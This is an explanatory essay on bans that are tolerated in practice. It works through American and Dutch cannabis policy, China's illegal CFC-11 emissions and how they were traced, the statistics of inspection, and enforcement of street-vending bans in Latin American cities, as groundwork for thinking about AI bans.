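# Activities that are banned but tolerated, and what they imply for bans on AI

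## What it means for an activity to be banned but tolerated

Twenty-four American states let adults use cannabis recreationally, and most of them license shops to sell it. All of these sales are federal crimes, but recent administrations have given little priority to prosecuting them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026).

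The federal law against those sales is a formal ban, which is a prohibition written in a law, regulation, official order or treaty in force (lawyers call this the position *de jure*). The enforcement gap is the difference between what a ban forbids and what happens in practice, or *de facto*. A minister's speech or a company's pledge to abstain is not a formal ban, even if newspapers call it one. A lack of prosecutions doesn't show a gap by itself, because there would also be none if everyone obeyed, so there must be evidence that people still do what the ban forbids. For cannabis in the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Status of Marijuana and the Policy Gap with States* (2026) cites a national survey for 2024, which estimated that 44.3 million people aged 12 or older had used it in the past month.

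Gaps like this one exist under both authoritarian and democratic governments, and in areas as different as whaling and company ownership. In China, for example, cryptocurrency mining continued after a national ban. These gaps matter for AI because governments have begun to ban certain uses of AI and the export of certain AI chips. Some people also want to ban the largest training runs, in which developers use many chips at once to adjust an AI model's parameters on data. Nobody can tell from the wording of such a ban whether it will stop the activity.

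### Five situations that look alike

Unenforced bans look much alike to an observer. The table separates five situations that people often confuse, using the example of an invented town that forbids its workshops to burn coal.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The state lacks the staff, money, information or control over its officials to enforce | One inspector covers 400 workshops and has no car |
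| Forbearance | Officials who could enforce choose not to, and could change their minds | The inspector sees the smoke and leaves the workshops alone until after the election |
| Declared toleration | A published policy of not prosecuting something that remains illegal | The council announces that it will not fine workshops with fewer than ten workers |
| Disguised compliance | Violators arrange, label or report the activity so that it appears lawful | A workshop shows the inspector a gas boiler and burns coal at night |
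| Official complicity | Officials profit from, protect or run the activity | The inspector's brother sells the coal |

Inability and forbearance are the easiest to confuse, since an official who prefers not to act has a reason to claim a lack of staff. The political scientist Alisha Holland, who studied squatters and street vendors in Latin American cities, uses "forbearance" only for non-enforcement that is both intentional and revocable. Revocability matters to the people concerned because a street vendor whom the police have ignored for ten years still has no right to trade on the pavement.

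Inability to enforce a ban can also result from somebody's choice. If a legislature passes a ban but doesn't fund inspectors, it leaves officials unable to enforce it, so it is a little misleading to say that "the state" could not act.

Declared toleration is forbearance that officials have put in writing, but most forbearance is never written down. When the political scientist Schuyler Wallace surveyed American district attorneys around 1930, almost all of the roughly 300 who replied admitted that their statute books held many laws they never enforced. Publishing the policy tells violators what they can get away with and gives opponents something to attack. In *The Enforcement Mess*, an essay on federal non-enforcement, the law professor Price (2020) writes that American courts can act effectively against non-enforcement only when the executive has stated a definite permission, which a court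 can then set aside.

Of the five, only disguised compliance is something the violator does. It may fool an honest inspector, or give one who is willing to overlook the violation an excuse to close the case. Complicity changes what the official wants, because an official who sells the coal will resist if a superior insists on action, while one who merely looks away has little to lose.

One case can combine several of these. Suppose the town's inspector really cannot visit all 400 workshops, spends her visits on owners without friends on the council, accepts boiler certificates she knows are false, and has that brother in the coal trade. More staff would solve only the first of these problems.

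### Declared toleration in the Netherlands

The standard example of declared toleration is the Dutch *gedoogbeleid*, or toleration policy, on coffeeshops, which are cafés that sell cannabis. Selling the drug remains an offence, but prosecutors leave a coffeeshop alone if it keeps to published conditions on matters such as advertising, hard drugs, minors and the amount sold to each customer. The policy turned fifty in 2026, and Bax (2026) marked the anniversary in a trade press article, *Vijftig jaar gedoogbeleid*, with a plea for pride in the country's coffeeshops.

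EenVandaag's *Neemt hierdoor de criminaliteit af?* (2026), a Dutch public broadcaster's guide, explains that coffeeshops may sell weed and hash, but growing cannabis and buying it to stock the shops remain illegal. Even a shop that meets every condition for selling therefore has to get its stock from criminals. High Times' *Cheaper Flower, More Choice, No Surge in Use* gives the usual name for this, the "backdoor problem".

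Since 7 April 2025 the government has been testing a way around it. Coffeeshops in ten municipalities may sell only cannabis from licensed growers, while researchers follow ten comparison municipalities where the old toleration policy still applies. The first results came out in September 2026, in RAND's *Onderzoek Experiment gesloten coffeeshopketen* (2026). The researchers interviewed 85 people involved in the trade or its supervision, surveyed 865 coffeeshop visitors and read the menus of 134 shops, then compared how the two groups of municipalities had changed since the baseline. Where the supply was legal, weed became cheaper, the choice widened, and the authorities could follow the product from grower to shop. But the illegal market stayed active, largely because its dealers charge less and sell larger quantities, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the experiment had yet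 affected its size.

That result covers the first year, which included an early shortage of legal hash, and the researchers call it exploratory. ANP's *Illegale markt bleef rol spelen in eerste maanden van wietproef* reports that the responsible ministers agree it is too early for conclusions. Outside the ten municipalities, the Netherlands in November 2026 still tolerates the sale of cannabis but forbids its supply.

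### American cannabis, and what toleration is worth in court

In the United States, the legal position differs between medical and recreational cannabis, and it changed during 2026. In 1970, Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the strictest of the five lists in the Controlled Substances Act. By March 2026, 40 states had comprehensive medical cannabis laws, but states cannot change federal law, so a shop with a state licence still committed a federal crime by selling cannabis.

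Congress itself wrote the toleration of medical cannabis into law. Every budget since fiscal year 2015 has included a clause that forbids the Justice Department to spend money on preventing states from carrying out their own medical cannabis laws. Courts read the clause as a bar to prosecuting people who follow those laws. The clause limits enforcement only for as long as Congress keeps renewing it, and the conduct remains a crime, as the Congressional Research Service points out. This is an odd case for the table above, because Congress both published a policy of non-prosecution and carried it out by making federal prosecutors unable to act.

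Recreational cannabis never had that protection. As Price recounts, the Obama administration announced a policy of not prosecuting the state-licensed trade, and the first Trump administration tried to repeal it, but prosecutors continued to leave the trade mostly alone. The toleration was once a declared policy and now rests only on prosecutors' restraint, though customers would notice very little change.

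On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III, a list for drugs with an accepted medical use. A medical business that registers with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can now comply with the Controlled Substances Act, because the law has changed to allow what such businesses were already doing. Recreational cannabis stays in Schedule I. According to *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026), final briefs were filed in early November in a hearing on whether to move it too, and the judge has yet to decide. Recreational sales would remain a federal crime even if it moved to Schedule III.

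The medical side is not settled either. Opponents have asked a federal appeals court in Washington to undo the April order, and both sides' proposed briefing schedule runs to February 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026). On 30 October, DEA guidance gave medical businesses with timely applications until 29 November to stop trading with firms outside the new federal system. The same court paused that part of the guidance on 25 November without ruling on its merits, according to the National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit*.

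Two days before the pause, government lawyers had told the court that state-licensed businesses have "no reliance interests in violating federal law". The quotation comes from MMJ International Holdings' *DOJ Tells Federal Appeals Court That State Marijuana Operators Violated Federal Law* (2026), a press release by a drug developer critical of the April order, so its commentary deserves some caution. But the legal point is an ordinary one. Price explains that announcing non-enforcement generally does not stop the government from prosecuting later. The Supreme Court has protected defendants whom the government told that their conduct was *lawful*, but not those to whom it only promised leniency. If a promise of leniency were a defence, officials could in effect repeal any law they disliked by inviting people to break it. The Court made an exception in 2020, when it stopped the first Trump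 administration from ending a programme of non-enforcement in immigration because officials had not weighed the interests of people who had relied on it. Price thinks that decision applies only to that case.

Being illegal can also cost a tolerated business money, even if it is never prosecuted. The federal tax code denies ordinary business deductions to anyone who trades in Schedule I or II drugs, so recreational cannabis shops pay tax that a wine merchant would not.

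### Why an order weakens on its way down

A legislature that bans an activity depends on others to enforce the ban. A ministry turns the law into instructions, a local office receives them along with many other instructions, and an inspector may or may not visit a workshop to check. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who has different interests and knows more about what is going on.

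Legislators get credit for a ban on the day they pass it, while the burden of enforcing it comes later and falls on other people. Price describes this in American criminal law, where Congress can enact harsh and sweeping statutes expecting prosecutors to drop the marginal cases. He thinks non-enforcement then keeps bad laws on the books by relieving the pressure to amend them. The ministry responsible for a ban has more laws than it has the budget to enforce, and its officials would like to report success. Local offices depend on local employers for tax and jobs, and their superiors usually judge them on several targets, some much easier to check than others. That favours selective implementation, in which local officials carry out some central orders strictly and ignore others. Inspectors may also be reluctant to enforce a ban against people who live next door to them.

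These losses compound quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the ministry, the local office and the inspector each pass on 70 per cent of the effort that the level above intended. Only about a third of the effort the legislature intended (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) reaches the workshop, even though no one has defied an order or taken a bribe. The legislature may not find out, because each level relies on the level below to report on its own performance. A government can overcome this for a while with an enforcement campaign, a short, intense drive of inspections and closures ordered from above, but the campaign doesn't change the interests of the local office and the inspector.

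### When breaking the ban pays, and when enforcing it does

The economist Gary Becker gave the violator's side of the problem its usual form in 1968. Breaking a ban pays when

gain > chance of punishment × penalty

The gain is how much more the violator earns than they would from the best lawful alternative. The chance of punishment is the chance that someone discovers the violation and that someone actually collects a penalty for it, so it is normally well below the chance of discovery.

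The official has a sum to do as well. Enforcing pays when

reward for enforcing > cost of enforcing + income lost

The reward for enforcing the ban includes promotion, praise and avoiding trouble with superiors. Enforcement also takes staff time, leads to court cases and angers voters. The income lost is the taxes and fees the activity brings the office, and the bribes or share of the profits it brings a complicit official. The two conditions are connected because the violator's chance of punishment depends largely on what the official decides.

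In the invented town, a workshop saves $100,000 a year by burning coal, and the fine is $500,000. The inspector's office punishes one such workshop in 500 each year. These numbers are also invented.

| | Fine | Yearly chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Does coal pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As things stand | $500,000 | 1 in 500 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Fine ten times heavier | $5,000,000 | 1 in 500 | $10,000 | Yes |
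| Old fine, regular enforcement | $500,000 | 1 in 4 | $125,000 | No |

Raising the fine tenfold adds $9,000 to the expected penalty, but the owner is still $90,000 better off burning coal. To deter him by the fine alone, the council would have to set it above $50 million, which a workshop worth $2 million cannot pay. A fine of $2 million would already bankrupt the workshop, and at a one in 500 chance, that is an expected loss of only $4,000.

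Suppose closing the furnace would earn the office credit with the ministry worth $20,000. The case would cost $15,000 to bring, and the town would lose $60,000 in taxes if the workshop shut. Enforcing the ban would therefore bring in $20,000 and cost $75,000, so the office leaves the furnace alone. The heavier fine doesn't change this calculation unless the office keeps some of the money. It might even raise the office's costs, because an owner who faces ruin will hire better lawyers.

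Real people are less calculating than this. Many obey a law because it is the law, and some will avoid even a tiny risk of ruin. Price allows that criminal laws that prosecutors apply with moderation may deter people by signalling disapproval. The two conditions best describe people with a lot of money at stake, who are often the ones a ban most needs to deter.

### The questions to ask, in order

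Someone who wants to know whether a particular ban binds can work through five questions.

1. **How large is the gap?** The best evidence is an independent trace, meaning evidence of the activity that neither the violator nor the local official controls, such as gas in the air.
2. **Why does it exist?** More staff may cure inability. They do little about forbearance, since the officials already in post could have acted.
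3. **Is the compliance genuine?** If violators have only relabelled the activity, the gap is larger than it first seemed and needs measuring again.
4. **Are officials involved?** Where they are, their own reports are poor evidence, and new powers may strengthen the very people who protect the trade.
5. **What would change it?** A proposal has to alter one of the terms in the two conditions, and by enough to reverse the result. In the invented town that could mean paying the office for the taxes it would lose, or giving the decision to someone who would not lose them.

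## Measuring how far a ban is obeyed

To find out how large an enforcement gap is, most people would start with the number of violations that officials have recorded. The trouble is that this number depends on the officials as much as on the violators:

recorded violations = actual violations × share that officials find and record

The number of recorded violations depends on how hard inspectors look as well as on how many people break the ban. A town that prosecutes three workshops a year for burning coal may have three offenders and thorough inspections, or 300 offenders and few inspections. When a government starts taking a ban seriously, its inspectors look harder, so recorded violations may rise while actual ones fall.

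China's record on CFC-11, an industrial gas that destroys the ozone layer, shows that an official count of violations can be far too low. According to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), the government counted 14 cases of illegal production between 2010 and the first half of 2018 and said it had destroyed 84 tonnes of the gas. During part of that period, eastern China was releasing thousands of tonnes a year more than before.

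### What to use instead of official counts

There are four common substitutes, and each is prone to its own kind of error.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent traces | Physical signs of the activity, such as gas in the air | Lawful activity can leave the same trace, so someone has to estimate how much of it is innocent |
| Random inspections | The share of sites that break the ban | Owners hide things if they know of the visit, and secret sites are not on the list |
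| Supply and sales records | Materials bought or products sold, compared with lawful demand | The amount of material that each violation uses is uncertain, and smugglers keep no records |
| Undercover interviews | What violators tell people they take for customers | Sellers exaggerate, and the people who answer may not be typical |

Some traces are less independent than they look. Some Chinese officials have manipulated the readings of pollution monitors, and estimates of hidden cryptocurrency mining have relied on internet addresses that miners can disguise. The ban on CFC-11 is a useful case because people applied versions of all four methods to it and got very different answers.

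### An unexpected rise

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to expand plastic foam, mostly for insulation. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required governments to phase it out along with the other chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Industrialised countries had to finish by the mid-1990s and developing countries by 2010. China joined in 1991 and reported that it had met its deadline.

Emissions did not stop in 2010, because old foam and refrigerators leak. Scientists use the word "bank" for the CFC-11 that factories have made but that has not yet escaped. With nobody adding to it, emissions should have fallen a little every year.

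Monitoring stations at remote sites around the world check this by measuring the concentration of the gas, from which scientists can work out the emissions:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount the atmosphere destroys

The atmosphere destroys roughly 2 per cent of its CFC-11 each year, so with no emissions the concentration would fall at about that rate. The stations recorded a fall of 0.8 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012, but only 0.5 per cent a year between 2014 and 2018, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), the official assessment by the treaty's scientific panel. More gas must therefore have been entering the air. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so the new source was probably in the north.

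Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues published the finding in May 2018. They estimated that global emissions in 2014–2016 were 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012, with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations measure the global total well because they are far from any source, but that distance makes it hard to trace emissions to a particular source. To locate the emissions, scientists needed stations just downwind of them. Two were in the right place: Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small island in the far south of Japan.

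When the wind reaches such a station from a region that emits CFC-11, the concentration rises above its background level for some hours or days. The researchers then use a transport model, a computer simulation of moving air based on weather records, to trace where that air had been over the previous days. A single spike is weak evidence of where the emissions came from, since the air may have crossed several provinces. But over several years the wind comes from many directions, and the researchers can look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the readings together. They did this with four modelling systems to check that the answer did not depend on which one they used.

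Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues published the result in May 2019. Emissions from eastern China had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 13,400 in 2014–2017, with the largest changes in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei in all four models. The increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, made up 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Chipperfield and colleagues later gave the share as 60 per cent, plus or minus 40, a much wider range.

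None of this proves that anyone was making new CFC-11, because the gas might have come from the bank, for example when old buildings were demolished. Rigby told Caixin that his team had considered demolition but thought it far too small to explain such a fast rise. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, also rose in eastern China, from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to about 10,000 in 2014–2017, according to Chipperfield and colleagues. Demolishing old buildings would not release carbon tetrachloride.

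### What manufacturers told the campaigners

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, started looking for the producers within weeks of Montzka's paper. Its researchers posed as buyers and used online trading platforms to contact 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers of their raw materials. Of the 21 that replied, 18 said they used CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) called this common practice across the industry.

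The firms said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and, they thought, worked better. EIA's explanation of the timing, which Yang (2024) relays in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, is that China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and then began to restrict HCFC-141b, the main legal substitute, which became more expensive. Dialogue Earth reported that some manufacturers had told the New York Times much the same. In terms of Becker's condition, the gain from breaking the ban had gone up while the chance of punishment remained low.

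Eighteen out of 21 is 86 per cent, but that is not a good estimate for the whole industry, because the firms were ones that advertised online and were willing to answer a stranger. A salesman also has a reason to assure a nervous customer that everyone uses CFC-11. EIA partly checked the firms' claims later in 2018, when it had a laboratory test foam from three of the companies. All the samples contained CFC-11, so at least those three had told the truth about using it.

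EIA also estimated that this use would cause emissions of between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year for 2012–2017, well within the range that Montzka's team had published for the global rise. The agreement is some evidence for both estimates, since interviews and air samples go wrong for unrelated reasons. It would be stronger evidence if EIA had made its estimate before it knew the figure it was trying to explain.

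### China's reply

EIA handed out its report at a meeting of the treaty's parties in July 2018, and the Chinese delegation was furious. It dismissed the report as "uncorroborated data obtained from unreliable sources", according to the meeting record that Yang quotes. Chinese authorities had by then followed up on 19 firms that EIA had named. They had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine, were waiting for test results from one and were still investigating nine. EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* summarises a later letter from the Chinese embassy in London, which gave new totals of 12 firms without CFCs, one with CFC-11 and six under investigation.

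The environment ministry then ran an enforcement campaign from August to October 2018. Its inspectors visited 1,172 enterprises and found CFC-11 in products from ten. China's own account, *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), which the UN Environment Programme circulated, lists six firms punished and fines totalling 1.4 million yuan. In November 2018, China's delegation admitted to the other parties that the country's system for monitoring these substances was extremely weak.

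The government still disputed the scale of the problem. Yao Bo, a researcher at the China Meteorological Administration, told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimate for eastern China could be off by nearly half. That is a fair criticism, but Rigby's team had already reported an error of 3,000 tonnes on an increase of 7,000 tonnes a year. Even the low end of that range, 4,000 tonnes a year, would still be a serious breach.

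Hu Jianxin of Peking University had a better objection, based on supply records. Making foam was thought to release only about a tenth of the CFC-11 used, so extra emissions of 7,000 tonnes a year would mean extra use of about 70,000 tonnes. That is more than China's whole production quota for HCFC-141b, and Hu asked who could be using so much.

The weak point is the assumption that only a tenth escapes. If that were right, the other nine-tenths would have stayed in the foam and added about 250,000 tonnes to the region's bank from 2014 to 2017. Chipperfield and colleagues put the addition between 2013 and 2018 at 112,000 tonnes at most. Their figure also comes from a model, but it suggests that well over a tenth escaped and that the illegal market was much smaller than Hu's calculation implied. This error is typical of supply records, because converting quantities of material into violations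 often involves a guess. Yao co-wrote the panel report and Hu sat on its advisory group, and the report attributes a large part of the global increase to eastern China.

### Emissions fall after the exposure

By 2019 the extra emissions had mostly stopped. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes that year, to the level of 2008–2012. Emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017. As a result, the panel expects only a small delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

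Yang credits the Chinese enforcement campaigns with the sharp decline. The University of Bristol, whose scientists worked on the measurements, says only that the authorities' efforts are likely to have contributed. This caution seems right, because emissions of related gases from eastern China started to fall earlier. Emissions of CFC-12, which is usually made in the same process as CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016, and those of carbon tetrachloride declined from about 2017. Illegal production may therefore have been shrinking before Montzka's paper came out, while foam makers used up their stocks. The exposure probably mattered a lot, but air samples cannot separate its effect from a decline that was already under way.

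Anyone who relied on the official count would have drawn the opposite conclusion, because suspected violations more than tripled in the year emissions collapsed. In 2018, inspectors tested products from 394 firms and found CFC-11 at ten. In the summer of 2019, they tested products from 322 firms in 11 selected provinces, and samples from 37 of those firms went to laboratories for a second test.

### What the air measurements could not show

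The models could locate the emissions only to within a province, so they could not identify any individual firm. They also could not show whether any official knew. Staff at a factory in Hebei told EIA that they received tips about central government inspections and that workers then hid the materials. Someone was evidently passing on warnings, but gas measurements cannot identify who it was.

The source of the rest of the global rise is still unknown, since few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia. The size of the whole violation is also uncertain. Chipperfield and colleagues put the total excess up to 2019 at between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. The range is so wide because the enforcement gap is the difference between measured emissions and what the old bank would have leaked anyway. Scientists measured the emissions quite well, but estimates of the leakage are much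 less certain.

Some emissions also come from lawful production. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). Reimann and colleagues now put the figure at about 3.6 per cent, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). A high reading of carbon tetrachloride may therefore come from a factory that has broken no rule.

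Similar discrepancies are still unexplained. Emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants, exceeded what countries reported for 2023 by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, according to an industry body's summary of the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025). The treaty's parties have been slow to pay for better monitoring coverage. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund, which supports developing countries under the treaty, agreed to pilot projects on atmospheric monitoring (*Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee*, 2026).

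### The arithmetic of inspections

Many banned activities leave no gas in the air to measure, so inspections may be the best evidence available. Simple probability determines how much a clean inspection record proves.

Suppose an inspector visits n sites chosen at random and finds nothing wrong at any of them. If a share p of all sites breaks the ban, the chance that one random site is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By the usual convention, the inspector can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is the value at which

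(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 clean visits, the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of sites break the ban. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 clean visits. The total number of sites hardly matters as long as it is large, so 60 clean random visits give about the same limit for 100,000 workshops as for 2,000.

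China's 2018 campaign shows how easy it is to misread the figures. Inspectors found ten violators among 1,172 enterprises, or less than 1 per cent, but they tested products at only 394. Foam makers buy CFC-11 already blended into other liquids, where only a test can detect it. Among the tested firms, the rate was 2.5 per cent. If those firms had been a random sample and the visits a surprise, the true rate would very probably have been below 5 per cent, whereas EIA's interviews only months earlier had produced a rate of 86 per cent.

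Warnings could explain a large part of that difference. Let d be the chance that a visit to a violator finds the violation. Each random visit then has a p × d chance of finding a violation, and the limit on p after n clean visits becomes 3/(n × d).

| Chance that a visit to a violator finds anything | What 60 clean visits prove |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | Fewer than about 5% of sites break the ban |
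| 50% | Fewer than about 10% do |
| 10% | Fewer than about 50% do |
| 5% | Practically nothing, since almost every site could be breaking it |

If nine out of ten violators hear of an inspection in time to hide their drums, half the industry could be breaking the law even when inspectors find no violations. Inspectors seldom know what share of violators are warned in time, but they can get some idea by sending a second team, without notice, to a few of the sites that the first team cleared.

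Undeclared sites are a worse problem, because extra visits to declared sites don't find them. Legal production of ozone-depleting substances in China is concentrated in about 50 companies, which Yang says face strict quotas and frequent inspections. An inspector could find all of them clean and still learn nothing about illegal production elsewhere. The three secret CFC-11 plants that the authorities destroyed in 2018 and 2019 were behind a seafood-processing workshop, in a machinery firm's idle plant and in an idle workshop at a resin maker. The ministry found them through intelligence, according to the report that UNEP circulated.

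Supply records can sometimes help detect sites like these. A hidden plant still needs carbon tetrachloride, and only 16 enterprises in China produce it as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 to check where the chemical went. This is much easier than watching an unknown number of sheds, but it misses any hidden plant that has another source.

Even an accurate violation rate measures only the share of sites that break a ban, not how much they produce. In 2015 the authorities in Shandong found that one company had illegally made 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11 in less than a year. A few producers of that size can make a production ban fail even if 99 per cent of sites obey it.

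### Why a list of failures gives no failure rate

CFC-11 is famous because the ban on it failed for several years. Far fewer people have heard of the ban on CFC-12, which had the same 2010 deadline in China, because a gas that declines more or less as planned doesn't attract undercover investigators or disputes at treaty meetings. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found evidence that the phase-out had succeeded. However, a sudden drop in emissions in about 2016 suggests that some production had continued until then.

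The choice of which bans to study can badly distort estimates of how often bans fail. Suppose ten out of 100 bans fail, and researchers write about eight of the failures, because they are interesting, but only two of the 90 successes. Bans would fail in 80 per cent of the published cases, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The studies may all be accurate and explain very well how a ban fails, but they can't show how often bans fail.

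There is also a bias in the other direction, because undetected violations never get onto a list of failures. If the same foam makers had been upwind of an ocean with no monitoring station, people would have known that emissions had risen but not where, and China might now be counted as a success.

To measure how often bans fail, researchers have to choose which bans to study before knowing how they turned out. They could do this with the Montreal Protocol by taking all of the around 100 substances it covers and comparing the measured emissions of each with what its phase-out should have produced. The result would apply only to similar bans, because anyone with the right instrument can detect these gases from another country, and governments may well enforce a ban more carefully when outsiders can check.

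## Finding out why officials do not enforce a ban

Suppose an investigator finds that 200 workshops in the invented town burn coal and that the town closed five of them last year. The gap is large, but these figures don't explain it. The mayor's explanation doesn't help much either, since he may blame a lack of inspectors whether or not that is the real reason.

Alisha Holland, who studied forbearance in Latin American cities, sets out three questions for checking such an explanation in *Voting for Forbearance* (2015). She first asks whether the state has the staff and money to punish offenders. If it does, she asks whether the people who carry out the law want something different from the people who wrote it. Lastly, she asks whether the government can withdraw its leniency. She counts an amnesty as legalisation because the government has given up its right to punish.

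The test of whether officials lack the capacity to enforce a ban is the hardest to apply. Holland expects a state without staff or money to fail everywhere in much the same way, whereas deliberate leniency should depend on who the offenders are and whose support the officials need. But a lack of resources can also make enforcement uneven, since an inspector without a car will visit some streets more often than others. Uneven enforcement is therefore weak evidence of deliberate leniency unless it follows political lines.

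### Street vendors in three capitals

Counts of police operations or recorded violations mean little unless one also knows how many offenders there are. Holland calls this the denominator problem in *The Distributive Politics of Enforcement*, and she addressed it by collecting figures for both enforcement and offences.

She chose Lima, Santiago and Bogotá, where the law bans street vendors or restricts them to certain hours, zones and products. In 2011 she or a research assistant interviewed the official in charge of street trading in each of 89 urban districts. They asked how many enforcement operations the district had carried out in each of the last three months and how many unlicensed vendors it had counted. In Santiago and Bogotá, an operation had to involve the national police to count. In Lima, where districts have their own police, an operation meant confiscating goods or equipment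 from a group of vendors.

The three cities differ in who decides on enforcement. Lima and Santiago elect a mayor in every district, and Santiago's national police normally clear vendors only when the district mayor asks. Bogotá elects one mayor for the whole city, who appoints the district administrators. If mayors limit enforcement because they need poor people's votes, poor districts should see less of it in Lima and Santiago, but not in Bogotá.

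Holland estimated the effect of poverty with a Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts of events:

log of expected operations = a + b × share of poor residents + effects of other characteristics

The other characteristics included the number of vendors, the district's budget and its population. The table compares a district where 50 per cent of residents are poor with one where 10 per cent are.

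| City | Who decides on enforcement | Unlicensed vendors | Operations in the poorer district |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lima | District mayors, with their own police | 117,000 | 78% fewer |
| Santiago | District mayors, through the national police | 53,000 | 73% fewer |
| Bogotá | One city mayor, through the national police | 74,000 | No significant difference |

A district in Lima that would carry out ten operations a month if few of its residents were poor would therefore carry out about two if half of them were. In Bogotá, operations rose with the number of vendors instead. Districts with two thousand more vendors had 67 per cent more operations, roughly as one would expect if the city sends its police where the problem is largest.

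### Ruling out money, influence and bribes

Differences in police budgets explain little or none of the weaker enforcement in poor districts of Lima and Santiago. In Lima, where districts pay for their own police, richer districts carried out more operations, but the budget explained only 1.5 per cent of the variation, while poverty explained 31 per cent. In Santiago, all the districts rely on the same national force, so differences in local police budgets cannot be the reason.

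Holland's *Forbearance* also compares street vending with ordinary crime in Santiago. If the police were simply weak in poor districts, they should make fewer arrests there for other offences too. Holland found no sign of this. Arrests rose with the number of reported crimes and were no lower in poor districts. She advises a lot of caution about this result, because the model is demanding and Santiago has only 34 districts. But the comparison is still useful elsewhere, because an office that enforces one law competently and ignores another probably doesn't lack staff.

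Middle-class residents may also get more of everything from the authorities, including police operations. That would explain the pattern of enforcement in Lima and Santiago without poor people's votes playing a part. But well-off residents of Bogotá have influence too, and their districts did not get more enforcement once Holland allowed for the number of vendors.

Bribery explains the pattern poorly. About half the officials in Lima thought that vendors commonly bribed the police, but their answers did not predict how much a district enforced the ban. In Santiago, none of the officials thought bribes were common, and in Bogotá only one did. None of the 31 leaders of vendors' groups whom Holland interviewed reported paying the police in either city. People have reasons to keep quiet about bribes, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of budgets.

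Enforcement in Bogotá also changed with the mayor. Antanas Mockus, who was elected in 2000 with support mainly from wealthier areas, oversaw almost 3,000 police operations against vendors. Luis Garzón, who won in 2003 with strong support from the poor, oversaw fewer than 100. Tax revenue grew over the period, so the city had not become too poor to enforce the ban. The number of vendors fell only slightly, from about 83,000 in 1996 to 79,000 in 2006. Garzón had told the press that he would not order the police to repress the vendors.

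A later mayor, Gustavo Petro, disbanded the police unit that handled street vendors. An investigator who then looked only at staffing would have concluded that Bogotá lacked the capacity to enforce its rules, and would have missed that a mayor had chosen to remove that capacity.

### Why a mayor would hold back

An elected official deciding whether enforcing a ban is worthwhile has to consider the votes it would lose. A mayor who clears vendors from a busy street takes away something worth a lot to them. Holland estimates that a vendor in Lima gains about $1,560 a year from working on such a street without paying rent, while one of the city's largest welfare programmes, which distributes milk, is worth about $115 a year to each poor family.

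Vendors are never more than 8 per cent of the electorate in the districts Holland studied, so their own votes cannot explain much. She thinks other poor voters treat enforcement as a clue to whose side a politician is on. She tested this with a survey experiment in Bogotá, in which people judged invented candidates. About 60 per cent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce the law would serve their interests, compared with 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce it.

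Local politicians seem to reason in the same way. More than two-thirds of the 69 Holland interviewed gave the "social cost" of enforcement as a reason to hold back in poor districts. In a summary for general readers, she recounts that some in Chile feared clearing the streets would make them look "worse than Pinochet", the country's former dictator.

### Weak points in the evidence

The study has several weaknesses that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. The office responsible for enforcement supplied both the number of operations and the number of vendors, so neither figure is independent. About half the vendor counts came from local censuses, and the rest were inspectors' estimates. Holland checked the counts where she could. In Santiago, they correlated at 0.8 with a separate 2010 census, which is quite reassuring, but that comparison doesn't test the number of operations.

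Causation also runs in both directions, because vendors move to places where the police leave them alone. The finding that poverty had no effect in Bogotá is less convincing because the city has only 19 urban districts.

Holland also expected mayors with a secure hold on office to enforce more in poor districts, since they could lose some votes and still be re-elected. In Lima, re-elected mayors of typical poor districts carried out 21 per cent more operations than first-term mayors, although the result was not statistically robust. In Santiago, re-elected mayors carried out 81 per cent fewer. She suggests that some of them may have become secure by leaving the vendors alone. That is plausible, but if her theory can explain both results, neither gives it much support.

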